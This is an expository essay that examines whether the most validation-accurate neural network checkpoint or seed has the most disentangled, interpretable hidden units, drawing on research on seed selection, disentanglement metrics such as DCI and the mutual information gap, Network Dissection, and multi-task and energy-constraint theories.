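# Does the network with the best validation accuracy have the cleanest internal representations?

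## The claim and the argument behind it

Interpretability research studies which parts of a trained neural network respond to which features of the input, and how those responses combine into an answer. Researchers usually study the network that scored highest on examples held out from training, because that is the one people will go on to use. Some researchers also expect this network to have the cleanest internal representations, with a separate part of the network for each property of the input. That is a claim about how networks learn, and it could be false even though the practical reason for choosing the highest scorer is a good one.

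### From random weights to checkpoints

Suppose someone wants a program that names what is in a small drawing. Each drawing has one red, green or blue shape (a circle, a square or a triangle) somewhere on a white page. The right answer is the colour plus the shape, as in "red square", so there are nine possible answers. Shape, colour and position are the *factors* of the input, meaning properties that vary independently of one another. The answer depends on shape and colour but not on position.

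A neural network for this job takes in pixel values and outputs nine probabilities. The *hidden units* lie between the input and the output. Each one adds up the numbers it receives, giving some more weight than others, applies a simple function to the sum (a common one turns negative sums into zero), and passes on the result, called its activation. The network's *representation* of a drawing is the pattern of activations across all the hidden units. If a unit is strongly active for red drawings and inactive for all others, regardless of the shape or its position, a person can tell from that unit alone whether a drawing is red. A representation is *disentangled* when each factor has its own unit or small group of units, though researchers disagree about the exact definition.

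The weights start out as random numbers. In training, a program feeds the network batches of labelled drawings, computes the *loss*, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from the right answers, and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through all the training drawings is an *epoch*. A *training run* is the whole process, and it produces a sequence of *checkpoints*, one for each epoch, as Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) describe in *Don't stop me now*. A checkpoint is the full set of weights at that point in training, so each one is a working network.

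The randomness comes from a *seed*, a number that starts the computer's random number generator. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) says the generator typically sets the starting weights, and often also which training examples go into which batch and which units the training program randomly switches off during training. Changing only the seed therefore gives a different network from the same training procedure.

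A large network can memorise its training drawings, including any wrong labels, so its score on those drawings doesn't show how well it will do on new ones. Developers therefore split their labelled examples into three sets. They fit the weights to the training set, then use the validation set to choose between versions of the network. *Validation accuracy* is the share of validation examples that a version gets right. Developers don't use the test set until they have chosen a version. Out of fifty versions, the one with the highest validation accuracy probably scored so well partly because it is good and partly because it was lucky on those particular examples, and that luck won't carry over to new examples.

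Kwon, Somaiya and colleagues (2026) provide a small example in *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding*. They recorded one person's brain activity while the person silently said the digits zero to nine, 12,000 times in total. They used 10,000 recordings for training and 1,000 each for validation and test. Then they trained a simple network with one hidden layer, tried seven layer sizes from 32 to 2,048 units, and kept the size with the best average validation accuracy, which was 1,024 units. Networks of that size averaged 26.8% on the validation set and 22.6% on the test set, where guessing would get 10%. The drop may have more than one cause, since the test examples came from a separate block of recordings, but the test accuracy is the estimate of performance on new data.

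### Choosing a checkpoint and choosing a seed

Say the shape network trains for 100 epochs. Its validation accuracy rises quickly, levels off, peaks at epoch 60 and then falls slightly as the network begins to fit quirks of the training drawings. The checkpoint from epoch 60 is the *peak checkpoint*. Developers can look for it in two ways. In what Apicella and colleagues call post-hoc selection, the developer completes the run and then goes back to the best epoch. In early stopping with "patience", the developer ends the run when the validation score hasn't improved for a set number of epochs, and keeps the best checkpoint so far. Kwon and colleagues used a patience of 20 epochs and a maximum of 200. Patience saves computing time, but it can miss a later, higher peak because training stops before reaching it.

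The choice of validation score also matters. Accuracy only counts right answers, so a correct "red square" at 51% probability is worth as much as one at 99%, although the loss is much lower at 99%. The two scores can therefore peak at different epochs. Apicella and colleagues compared several such criteria on 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets, and none was best in every case. When training ran to the end, selecting by the measure the developer ultimately cares about often did as well as selecting by a loss, or better. With patience-based early stopping, the ranking changed, and selecting by that measure sometimes left a larger gap to the best checkpoint of the full run. The peak checkpoint is the one with the highest validation *accuracy*, so a lab that selects by validation loss may end up with a nearby checkpoint instead.

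Choosing a seed is a separate step, in which a lab trains the same network several times, changing only the seed, and keeps the best run. Bethard reviewed 85 language-processing papers that mention random seeds and found 12 that chose their model this way. He considers this safe because a seed is a setting like any other and worth tuning. Labs still do it. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a recipe for turning raw language models into assistants, reports fine-tuning models of two sizes with several seeds and keeping the run with the best average benchmark score for each size. *I Know What I Don't Know* (2026) trained networks from seven seeds in each of eight domains and used the seed with the highest validation accuracy in all later experiments. The winning seed beat the average seed by at most 0.6 of a percentage point.

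The lead can be much bigger. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, 2,100 times across four tasks, changing only the random seeds. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, their best run reached 77.3%, while earlier publications had reported about 70% for the same model. They used separate seeds for the starting weights of the final layer and for the order of the training data, and found that the two contributed about equally to the spread in scores. The best score rose with the number of runs and was still rising at the largest number they tried.

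Some seed selection is unintentional. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) points out that a researcher who repeatedly adjusts a model and keeps the changes that help is also scanning seeds. Even an adjustment that does nothing useful has the same effect as trying a new seed.

Labs often choose among both checkpoints and seeds, taking the peak checkpoint of each run and then the highest of the peaks. These are different comparisons. Two checkpoints from one run are the same network at different points in training. Unit 12 at epoch 60 developed from unit 12 at epoch 40, so it makes sense to ask whether it has become a cleaner detector of red. Units in runs with different seeds don't correspond in this way. Unit 12 might respond to red in one run and to triangles in the other, while the second run's red detector, if it has one, is unit 200. Trott (2025) makes the same point in *Toward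 a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* about attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. A head's place within its layer is arbitrary, so the third head won't necessarily do the same job in two models.

There are two claims here. The first is that, within a run, the hidden units are cleanest when validation accuracy peaks. The second is that, among runs that differ only in seed, the most accurate run has the cleanest hidden units. Either could hold without the other. For example, the hidden units in every run of the shape network might get cleaner until accuracy peaks and less clean afterward, while the run with the cleanest units ranks sixth out of ten in accuracy.

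### The four premises

The expectation turns up more often as a background assumption than as an argument. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 copies of BERT for other people to study. They released the longer-trained version "under the assumption that higher-performing models are more interesting objects of study". ("More interesting" isn't yet "cleaner", but the step is a short one.) Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, gave a name to the broader belief that better performance brings better internal representations, in order to dispute it. Written out, the argument for the peak model goes like this:

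1. To reach high validation accuracy, a network must have captured the factors that decide the answer.
2. Capturing those factors means giving them separate hidden units.
3. Of two networks or checkpoints, the more accurate one has done this more fully.
4. The peak in validation accuracy picks out the more accurate one.

Therefore the peak model is the cleanest one to interpret.

The drawings make Premise 1 plausible. A network that had learned shape but not colour would have to guess between red, green and blue, and would be right about a third of the time. One that gets 98% of new drawings right must have learned both. The general idea goes back at least to Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012). Their review, *Representation Learning*, starts from the observation that a learning algorithm's success generally depends on how it represents its data. They hypothesised that some representations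 entangle and hide the factors behind the data more than others do. On this view, separating the factors should help, because what a network learns about one factor mostly carries over to new combinations of the rest. For example, a network that has learned to recognise red in circles can also recognise it in triangles.

Premise 2 is about how information is laid out in the network, rather than whether it is there. It is appealing because of what people have found inside trained networks. For example, one network trained to recognise places had a hidden unit that picks out table lamps, although it was never given lamp labels. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, took such findings as a sign that networks "may be learning disentangled representations spontaneously", and built a method for checking. In the shape network, premise 2 would mean that some units represent colour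 and others represent shape.

Under premise 3, separation is a matter of degree and rises with accuracy. The best-known statement of something like this is a secondhand account, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), in which the researcher Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub, described the views of Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Olah replied that the account was pretty accurate. His theory was that middling models are hard to interpret because they lack the capacity to represent the full concepts they need, so they use confused ones that don't quite match. Stronger models have room for the real concepts. His example was the image classifier InceptionV1, which was both stronger and more interpretable than AlexNet. He expected the trend to last until about human-level performance, after which the concepts would stay crisp but become increasingly alien to people.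 Olah was comparing different designs, whereas premise 3 needs the same relation to hold between checkpoints or seeds of a single design, which all have the same number of units and weights.

Premise 4 is about measurement. In *Intersection of Parallels as an Early Stopping Criterion*, Vardasbi, de Rijke and Dehghani (2022) state that ordinary early stopping assumes the score on held-out data is an unbiased stand-in for the score on the test set. They also point out that a small validation set gives a noisy estimate, while a large one leaves fewer examples for training. If one seed gets 98.1% on 1,000 validation drawings and another gets 97.9%, the difference is two drawings, and premise 4 requires that the first network really is the better one.

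The first two premises are about any network that does well. The last two compare networks, so each needs to be judged separately for checkpoints and for seeds.

### What hangs on it

None of this matters much to someone who only wants to know how one deployed network works. They should study that network, whether or not its representations are clean. But most interpretability researchers are looking for general truths about models, and, as Trott observes, they can only examine particular ones. If they find a mechanism in GPT-2, they need a reason to expect it in another model. The four premises would supply part of that reason. If accuracy pushes the deciding factors into separate units, then the most accurate network gives the clearest view of the structure that all good networks are approaching.

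*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026) is an example of generalising from one network to many. The researchers trained seven designs of image classifier to recognise ten kinds of scene, stopping each early based on validation loss and restoring its best weights. They then examined the 64 hidden units in one late layer of the design with the highest validation accuracy, 92.71%. For each unit, a reasoning program compared the images that activated it strongly with those that barely did, and proposed a concept that distinguished them, such as "crosswalk" or "skyscraper". The researchers then collected pictures of that concept from the web and confirmed the label if at least 80% of them activated the unit. Of the 64 units, 32 passed, and 29 of those also passed a statistical test. An earlier study had confirmed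 19 units in the best-performing network on another set of scenes. The researchers concluded from these two networks, each the best-performing on its own data, that "robust neuron-concept associations emerge consistently across datasets".

Sellam and colleagues distinguish between an *artifact*, which is a single trained network, and the *procedure* that made it, which could have made many others. A finding about the artifact may not hold for the procedure. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied fifty training runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. They warn that conclusions from single runs "may be misleading or incomplete", although their own runs mostly developed alike.

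Kwon and colleagues needed a single network to find out which moments of the brain signal carried the digit. From ten seeds, they chose one whose validation accuracy was closest to the median, rather than the highest. Four seeds tied, so they broke the tie by choosing a test score near the middle as well, because choosing the top score would have favoured "an unusually lucky run".

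## What it means for hidden units to separate the factors of the input

A network can be said to have "captured" colour and shape under several quite different arrangements of its hidden units, and each factor has its own unit in only some of them. According to premise 2, however, a network that has captured both factors represents them in separate hidden units.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

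A factor is *decodable* if some model, however complicated, can predict its value from the activations. Researchers test this by training a *probe*, a separate model that predicts the factor, while keeping the network's weights fixed. Two factors are *linearly separated* if each has its own direction in activation space, the space with one axis per hidden unit. One fixed weighted sum of the activations then tracks the first factor and ignores the second, and another does the reverse. The layer is *disentangled* if each factor has its own unit or small group of units. A unit is *easy to describe* if a person who has seen some of the inputs that activate it can predict which others will.

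Being able to decode a factor from the hidden units is weak evidence that they separate it. Colour and shape are fully decodable from the raw pixels of a drawing, so when a flexible probe succeeds on the hidden units, the probe itself may have done most of the separating. A factor can also be decodable without having its own direction. Suppose every drawing is red or blue, and two hidden units jointly encode the colour. For red drawings the units are both on or both off, and for blue drawings exactly one is on. Each unit is on half the time for either colour, so no weighted sum of the two correlates with colour, but a probe that checks whether the units match gets every drawing right.

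Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, found a real example while studying networks that predict the properties of molecules. Steier wanted to remove a molecule's composition (which elements it contains, and in what proportions) from the representation, so he used a linear regression to predict the activations from the composition, then subtracted those predictions. A molecule's average atomic mass depends only on its composition, so removing composition should have removed it too. After the subtraction, a linear probe couldn't recover average atomic mass, but gradient-boosted trees, a much more flexible kind of probe, still explained 68% to 95% of its variance. The subtraction had removed the direction that a linear probe could use, while the information remained in a nonlinear form.

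### The same information, turned by 45 degrees

Premise 2 also needs the step from linearly separated to disentangled, and a little arithmetic is enough to break it. Take two independent factors, *a* and *b*, with equal variance. One network, the plain one, stores them in two hidden units as

(a, b).

Another, the rotated one, stores them as

((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2).

These are the same points, measured along axes at 45 degrees to the old ones. If a = 3 and b = 1, the plain network's units have activations of 3 and 1, and the rotated network's have 2.83 and 1.41.

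Suppose the next layer of the plain network computes 2a + b, which is 7. The rotated network gets the same answer with weights of 2.12 and 0.71, since 2.12 × 2.83 + 0.71 × 1.41 ≈ 7. In general, if the plain network has weights w₁ and w₂, giving the rotated network weights (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and (w₁ − w₂)/√2 makes their outputs identical for every input. Their accuracy and loss are therefore the same on any dataset, including the validation set. Both factors can also be recovered linearly from either network. In the rotated network, adding the two units and dividing by √2 gives *a*, and subtracting the second from the first and dividing by √2 gives *b*.

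The individual units are very different, though. In the plain network, each unit has a correlation of 1 with its own factor and 0 with the other. In the rotated network, the covariance between the first unit and *a* is the variance of *a* divided by √2. The unit's variance equals that of *a*, so the correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The other three pairings of unit and factor have correlations of the same size (the second unit's correlation with *b* is negative). The two units are therefore equally good candidates for "the unit for *a*", and also for "the unit for *b*".

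None of this shows that training would ever produce the rotated network. But if it did, nobody could tell from the validation accuracy.

### Scores for data with known factors

The usual way to put a number on the difference comes from Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*. Their scores go by the name DCI, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. They need data whose factors someone already knows, usually because a computer drew the images. For each factor, a researcher trains a regressor to predict it from all the hidden units, and then reads off how important each unit was to the prediction. Let pᵢⱼ be the share of unit i's total importance that goes to factor j. With K factors, the unit's disentanglement score is

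Dᵢ = 1 − Hᵢ, where Hᵢ = −Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log_K pᵢⱼ.

H is the entropy of the shares. With this logarithm base, H ranges from 0, when the unit matters to a single factor, to 1, when it matters equally to all of them. The layer's score is an average over units, weighted by their importance so that idle units don't affect it.

In the plain network, each unit's shares are 1 and 0, so the entropy is 0 and the score is 1. In the rotated network, the two units have weights of 0.71 and 0.71 in the regressor for *a*, and 0.71 and −0.71 in the regressor for *b*. Importance is the absolute value of a weight, so each unit's shares are one half and one half, the entropy is 1, and the score is 0. The rotation takes the layer from the best possible score to the worst without changing what the network does. Most of the drop occurs in the first 10 degrees. At that point each unit still has a correlation of 0.98 with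 its main factor, but its shares are 0.85 and 0.15 and the score is 0.39.

The other two scores are completeness, which is high when each factor depends on one unit, and informativeness, which measures how well the regressors predict the factors.

Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, tried something close to the 45-degree example on real data. They used photographs of a robot arm with seven known factors, such as the colour of the object it holds, and pictures of cars with three. They mixed the true factor values together almost evenly and used the result in place of a network's activations. A linear probe recovered the factors perfectly. The disentanglement score should be 0 in theory, and came out between 0.08 and 0.21 depending on the dataset and the type of regressor. They also tested ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on everyday photographs. With a small neural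 network as the regressor, its representation of the robot arm scored 0.99 for informativeness and 0.16 for disentanglement. The mixed factor values had scored 0.13 for disentanglement on the same test. The classifier was never trained to identify the arm's factors, so this isn't a direct test of premise 2, but it does show that a trained network can hold almost all the information about the factors without separating them.

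A DCI score depends heavily on the regressor, which limits how far any one score can be trusted. Eastwood and colleagues also scored the raw pixels of the robot-arm photographs, and got 0.22 with the small neural network and 0.84 with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) scored pure noise and still got more than 0.3 with a lasso, a linear model that pushes small weights towards zero. The lasso can't predict anything from noise, but it leaves a few random weights nonzero, which makes some units look specialised. This is a good reason to always read the disentanglement score alongside the informativeness score.

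The formula can give too low a score to a unit that reflects one factor well and all the others equally badly. Such a unit ought to score high, but *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) gives an example of a representation with such units that scores only 0.6. The score is low because the small shares of importance on the other factors add up in the entropy. With ten factors, for instance, a unit with 82% of its importance on one factor and 2% on each of the other nine scores about 0.62.

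Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed a measure that needs no regressor, the *mutual information gap*. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing a unit's activation reduces the uncertainty about a factor. For each factor, a researcher takes the highest mutual information of any unit, subtracts the second highest, and divides by the factor's entropy, which is its total uncertainty before any activation is known. The gap is the average of these results over all factors and ranges from 0 to 1. In the rotated network, both units are equally informative about *a* (as long as the distribution of *b* is symmetric), so the gap is 0. Chen and colleagues included the subtraction partly to penalise rotated factors.

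The gap and the DCI disentanglement score agree on the plain and rotated networks, but they measure different things. The disentanglement score is high when each unit serves one factor, and the gap is high when each factor sits in one unit. They can disagree completely:

| How the layer stores the factors | DCI disentanglement | Mutual information gap |
|---|---|---|
| One unit for each factor | 1 | 1 |
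| Two factors turned by 45 degrees | 0 | 0 |
| Colour and shape both in a single unit | 0 | 1 |
| Each angle as a sine and a cosine, in two units | 1 (random forests) | 0 |

The third row describes a hypothetical shape network in which one unit has nine levels of activation, one for each answer, and all the other units are silent. That unit carries all the information about colour and shape, and the others carry none, so the gap is 1 for both factors. *FAVAE* (2019), which introduced a method for separating factors in sequences, reports that in practice strong training penalties can collect all the factors in one unit and produce a large gap, and it excluded those cases from its experiments.

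The fourth row comes from an experiment by Carbonneau and colleagues. An angle jumps from 360 degrees back to 0, so it is sensible to store it smoothly with a pair of units that follow its sine and cosine. Eastwood and Williams had seen very similar units in networks trained on pictures of a rotating teapot. If "disentangled" allows a small group of units to represent one factor, this layer is disentangled and the gap is too strict a measure.

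A low gap is also ambiguous, because it may mean that several units share a factor or that no unit carries it. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026) makes this point about the gap and two related scores, all of which become meaningless as the representation loses information about the input.

Both measures depend on someone supplying the list of factors, and more data won't remove that need. If *a* and *b* follow the same bell curve, the rotated pair has the same statistics as the original pair, and Eastwood and Williams warn that their disentanglement score isn't valid when the data determine the factors only up to a rotation. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved more generally that any set of independent continuous factors can be scrambled in infinitely many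 ways so that every new variable depends on every old one, while the overall distribution stays the same. Someone who has only the inputs therefore can't tell which set is the real one.

### Rotating a real network

Nobody has a complete list of factors for ordinary photographs, so Network Dissection, the method from Bau and colleagues, uses concepts that people have labelled. The researchers combined several collections of images in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and other concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. A hidden unit in this kind of network produces a map with one activation for each region of the image. For each unit, the researchers set a threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, and marked the parts of every image where its activation was above the threshold. Then they compared the marked area with the area labelled for each of 1,197 concepts. The score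 for a unit and a concept is the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one.

A unit with a score above 0.04 counts as a detector for that concept, and if it passes for several, only the best match counts. This standard is lenient, since two areas of 100 pixels each would pass if they shared eight. Bau and colleagues say that a different threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. A layer's overall score is the number of concepts with at least one detector.

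To check the labels, they showed people 15 image patches that strongly activated a unit and asked whether a phrase described most of them. They tested only units that people could label consistently. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, the raters accepted 82% of the human labels but only 37% of the automatic ones, because the colour and texture words in the collection didn't cover most of what those units respond to.

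Bau and colleagues then used the method to test whether training aligns concepts with single units, or whether a random mixture of units is as good a place to look for a concept, as earlier researchers had reported. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that classified places and multiplied their activations by a random rotation matrix, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of all the old ones. The rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts. When the researchers applied the rotation gradually, the number of concepts detected fell as the angle grew.

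The rotated layer is just as useful for recognising places. If Q is the rotation and g is the rest of the network, applying the reverse rotation Qᵀ and then g to the rotated layer gives exactly the original outputs. This is the same argument as in the 45-degree example, applied to a real network in 256 dimensions.

So high accuracy doesn't require interpretable units, and premise 2 isn't logically necessary. But the researchers made the rotated network by hand, and the trained network had detectors for five times as many concepts, so something about training favoured the units over random directions. A weaker version of premise 2 may still be true, in which training tends to separate the factors even though high accuracy doesn't require it.

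Network Dissection can't detect a concept that is missing from its labels, as its inventors point out. It also scores only single units, so it misses a concept represented by a clean direction across many units. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) add in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that matching a labelled concept isn't the same as making sense to a person.

### Selective units and describable units

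A cheaper measure, *class selectivity*, needs only the right answers. For each unit, take its average activation on the class that activates it most, μ_max, and its average activation over all the other classes, μ_rest. The selectivity is

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

For activations that are never negative, this is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

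Each class combines two factors, colour and shape, so a unit can have high class selectivity without isolating either. Suppose a unit in the shape network detects red perfectly, with an activation of 1 for every red drawing and 0 for every other drawing. Its average for "red square" is 1. Two of the eight other classes are red, so μ_rest is 0.25 and the selectivity is 0.75/1.25, or 0.6. A unit that responds only to red squares gets 1, although it mixes colour with shape. A unit that responds only to position gets 0. High class selectivity may therefore indicate that a unit is close to the network's output rather than that it has isolated a factor.

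A person could easily describe the red-square unit, but a unit can also score well on DCI and be hard to describe. For example, a unit might respond only to position, and be active when the centre of the shape falls in any of six columns of pixels scattered irregularly across the page. It carries no information about colour or shape, so DCI would give it a 1. But someone looking at the drawings that activate it would see shapes of every kind in no obvious arrangement, and would not know what to expect next.

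In the standard test of whether people understand a unit, a person looks at a set of images that strongly activate the unit and a set that barely activate it. The person then sees two new images, one of each kind, and has to pick the one that activates the unit strongly. Guessing would be right half the time. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) describes a dataset of more than 130,000 answers to such tests. It reports no meaningful relation between how few images a unit responds to and how easy the unit is to understand.

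Tests with people are slow and expensive. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the person with DreamSim, a model that rates how similar two images look and was tuned to match human judgements. For each of the two new images, a program computes the average similarity to the strongly activating set and subtracts the average similarity to the weakly activating set. The result is called Δ₊ for the image that activates the unit and Δ₋ for the other one. The program picks correctly if Δ₊ is larger. A standard S-shaped function turns the difference Δ₊ − Δ₋ into a probability of being right, and the average probability over 20 such pairs is the unit's *Machine Interpretability Score*. The researchers fitted only one constant, which sets how quickly the probability rises with the difference, using human answers for 5% of the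 rated units.

The score follows human results closely. Averaged over each network's units, it had a correlation of 0.98 with the human scores across nine vision models. Across individual units the correlation was 0.80, close to the ceiling of 0.82 that the researchers estimated from the noise in the human scores. To test whether the score could predict results in advance, they picked the 42 highest-scoring and the 42 lowest-scoring units that people hadn't yet rated in two networks, and gave the test to 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring units, worst on the low-scoring ones, and in between on randomly chosen units.

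The two-choice test has a flaw, and the automatic version may well share it. Colin and colleagues repeated the test but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no information about what the unit responds to. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. Apparently they could often rule out the wrong image by comparing it with the weakly activating ones. In the original study the ResNet-50 had looked slightly more interpretable, with 83% correct against 80%, but relative to these new baselines the ViT-B/32 looks more interpretable. A unit that responds to both cats and cars could also do well on the test, since a new picture of a car would still resemble the strongly activating set more than the weakly activating one. A high score is evidence that people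 can predict the unit's behavior at its extremes, which is a weaker claim than that the unit responds to a single thing.

Colin and colleagues instead used two tasks. People either clicked where they expected a feature to appear in a new image, or described the feature in their own words. The features were directions that a second network had extracted from each model, rather than single units. Some features are easy to locate but hard to describe, and others are the reverse. The people who wrote descriptions also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Of the six models, DINOv2 received the highest confidence ratings but came last both on the clicking task and on how well different people's descriptions agreed.

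## Does solving a task well force a network to separate its factors?

The rotated AlexNet does not show whether ordinary training tends to separate the factors when it produces good answers. The theoretical arguments for and against this conflict less than they seem to, because some are about directions in activation space and others are about single units.

Premise 1, that an accurate network must have captured the factors that decide the answer, needs some qualification, because how much information about those factors remains in the last hidden layer depends on the task. In the shape network, each of the nine answers specifies both the colour and the shape. Suppose the network instead had to answer yes or no to whether a drawing is red or square, but not both. It would have to use both factors to work this out, but its last hidden layer would only need to carry the yes or no, and a "yes"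 fits a red circle as well as a blue square. An early layer may therefore contain the colour even if the last one doesn't.

### Many questions about the same factors

A network that must solve many tasks involving the same factors can discard less information about them. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2025) proved a formal version of this idea in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*.

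In their setting, a point x has the factors as its coordinates, for example the amounts of food and water on offer. The network receives only a series of noisy measurements of x, each scrambled by a fixed function that never turns two different measurements into the same input. It must then answer several yes-or-no questions at once, such as "Is there more food than water?" Each answer depends on which side of a straight line x falls on in the plane of possible food and water amounts. With D factors, question i is whether cᵢ·x > bᵢ, where cᵢ is a unit vector perpendicular to the boundary and bᵢ sets the boundary's position.

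Vafidis and colleagues assume that the measurements are noisy, that the vectors cᵢ include at least D independent directions, and that the network is optimal. "Optimal" means that each output is the correct probability of a yes, given the measurements so far. The proof then has four main steps:

1. After t measurements with noise of standard deviation σ, the best estimate of x is their average, μ. The remaining uncertainty is a bell curve around μ with standard deviation σ/√t in every direction.
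2. Let k = c·μ − b be the distance from μ to a boundary, counted as positive on the "yes" side. The correct probability of a yes is p = Φ(k√t/σ), where Φ(v) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below v. Since Φ always rises, anyone who knows p can work backwards to the distance: k = (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(p).
3. Distances from enough boundaries fix a point, much as distances from phone masts fix the position of a phone. If the rows of a matrix C are the vectors cᵢ, then Cμ = k + b, so μ = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ(k + b).
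4. A network usually produces a probability by applying a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, to some number z. The sigmoid of z is almost the same as Φ(0.59z), so the two functions nearly cancel and k is roughly proportional to z. Each factor is therefore close to a weighted sum of the z's plus a constant, which means that it has its own direction.

For example, suppose σ/√t is 0.1 and the questions are whether food is above 0 and whether water is above 0.3. If the network outputs 84% and 2.3%, which are Φ(1) and Φ(−2), then μ is 0.1 above the food boundary and 0.2 below the water boundary. The best estimate is therefore 0.1 for both food and water, although the task doesn't require the network to output either number.

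The theorem also covers the angle between the directions. The weights that recover the factors are the rows of A = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ, and AAᵀ = (CᵀC)⁻¹. With many boundaries in random directions, CᵀC is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the rows of A are nearly at right angles. This result applies to the z's, the values just before the sigmoid, one for each question. If the z's are weighted sums of hidden units, the factors are linear in the hidden units too, but their directions there aren't necessarily close to right angles.

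Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which update their state with each new measurement, on two factors and 20 measurements per trial. They then trained a linear probe to recover the factors from each network's 64 hidden units, using only three of the four quadrants of the plane. In the fourth quadrant, the probe explained 96% of the variance in the factors (the median over five networks), compared with 97% for a probe trained on all four quadrants. Measurement noise limits any estimate to about 98%. The probe did badly when there were fewer questions than factors and improved once there were at least as many. The directions approached right angles as the researchers added questions. In a small transformer of the GPT-2 type, they were already close to right angles when the number of questions matched the number of factors.

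These experiments are good evidence that some kinds of competence lead to linearly separated factors. But premise 2 is about hidden units, and in both the recurrent network and the transformer, single hidden units responded to both factors.

The theorem shows that the network has to represent the plane of food and water, but the network can use any axes for that plane. If we describe the plane by the total of food and water and the difference between them, straight boundaries stay straight and randomly oriented boundaries stay randomly oriented. The same proof therefore shows that the total and the difference also get their own directions, at right angles to each other.

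The proof also depends on probabilities, which validation accuracy doesn't measure. A network that gave 100% or 0% for every question could be right just as often, but its outputs would contain no information about distance. The theorem requires noise because without it the correct probabilities are all 0 or 1. When Vafidis and colleagues trained a recurrent network without noise, it didn't learn the two-dimensional map. Training with extra noise lowered classification accuracy to the low 90s, but the probe did better in the unseen quadrant. Every test used the same amount of noise. Here a clearer layout went with lower training accuracy, but the noisier data also made the task harder, so this isn't the same as comparing two checkpoints or seeds on one task.

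Finally, the network has to answer the questions at the same time. In another experiment, a cue told the network which of two questions to answer on each trial: whether the first factor was larger than the second, or whether their sum was above zero. The decision boundaries for these questions together cover both directions of the plane, but the network only needed to track one quantity per trial. It developed a separate line of stable states for each question, in a different region of activation space, and the two factors were no longer decodable.

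### What can line up directions with units

For premise 2 to hold, something must favor representing each factor in an individual hidden unit over a mixture of units. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proposed that two constraints on biological neurons could do this. A neuron can't fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. An artificial network can have the same constraints if its hidden units use ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero, and its training loss penalizes large activations.

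The plain and rotated networks from earlier show why this matters. Let *a* and *b* be independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. Each unit needs a constant offset to keep its activation at zero or above, and the next layer can subtract that offset. In the plain network, each factor's lowest value is −1, so each unit needs an offset of 1. In the rotated network, (a + b)/√2 falls to −1.41 when both factors are at their lowest, so that unit needs an offset of 1.41. The other unit needs the same offset.

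Define a layer's energy as the average squared activation, summed over its units. For each unit this is the variance plus the square of the mean. The variance is 1/3 for every unit in both networks, so the energies are

plain: 2 × (1/3 + 1²) = 2.67

rotated: 2 × (1/3 + 1.41²) = 4.67.

The rotated layer therefore uses 75% more energy.

Whittington and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose that each activation is a weighted sum of the factors plus an offset, and let Mⱼₖ be the weight from factor k to unit j. The factors are independent, with mean 0, variance σ² and a range from −r to r. If the activations must be non-negative and their total variance is fixed at V, the lowest possible energy for a given M is

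(1 + r²/σ²)V + r² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|.

The first term is the same for every layer, and the second is a penalty for mixing that is zero only if no unit receives more than one factor. If the variance were not fixed, the minimum would be a layer in which every unit is inactive. In a trained network, some units must be active for the network to predict anything, and a penalty on the weights stops the network from shrinking its activations and compensating with very large weights in the next layer.

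To test this, the researchers trained linear networks with one hidden layer on data from six independent factors, mixed in both the inputs and the target outputs. With non-negative activations, an activity penalty and a weight penalty, the hidden units specialised in single factors. When the researchers removed any one of these three conditions, the units stayed mixed. This fits the recurrent networks of Vafidis and colleagues, which had ReLU units but no activity penalty, and whose units also stayed mixed. In deeper ReLU networks with nonlinear inputs, only the later layers separated the factors.

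This is the best available reason to expect factors in single units, but it depends on the penalties, since the plain and rotated networks are equally accurate. Whittington and colleagues note that weight penalties are common in machine learning and activity penalties are less so. An ordinary classifier with ReLU units and a weight penalty therefore meets only some of the conditions.

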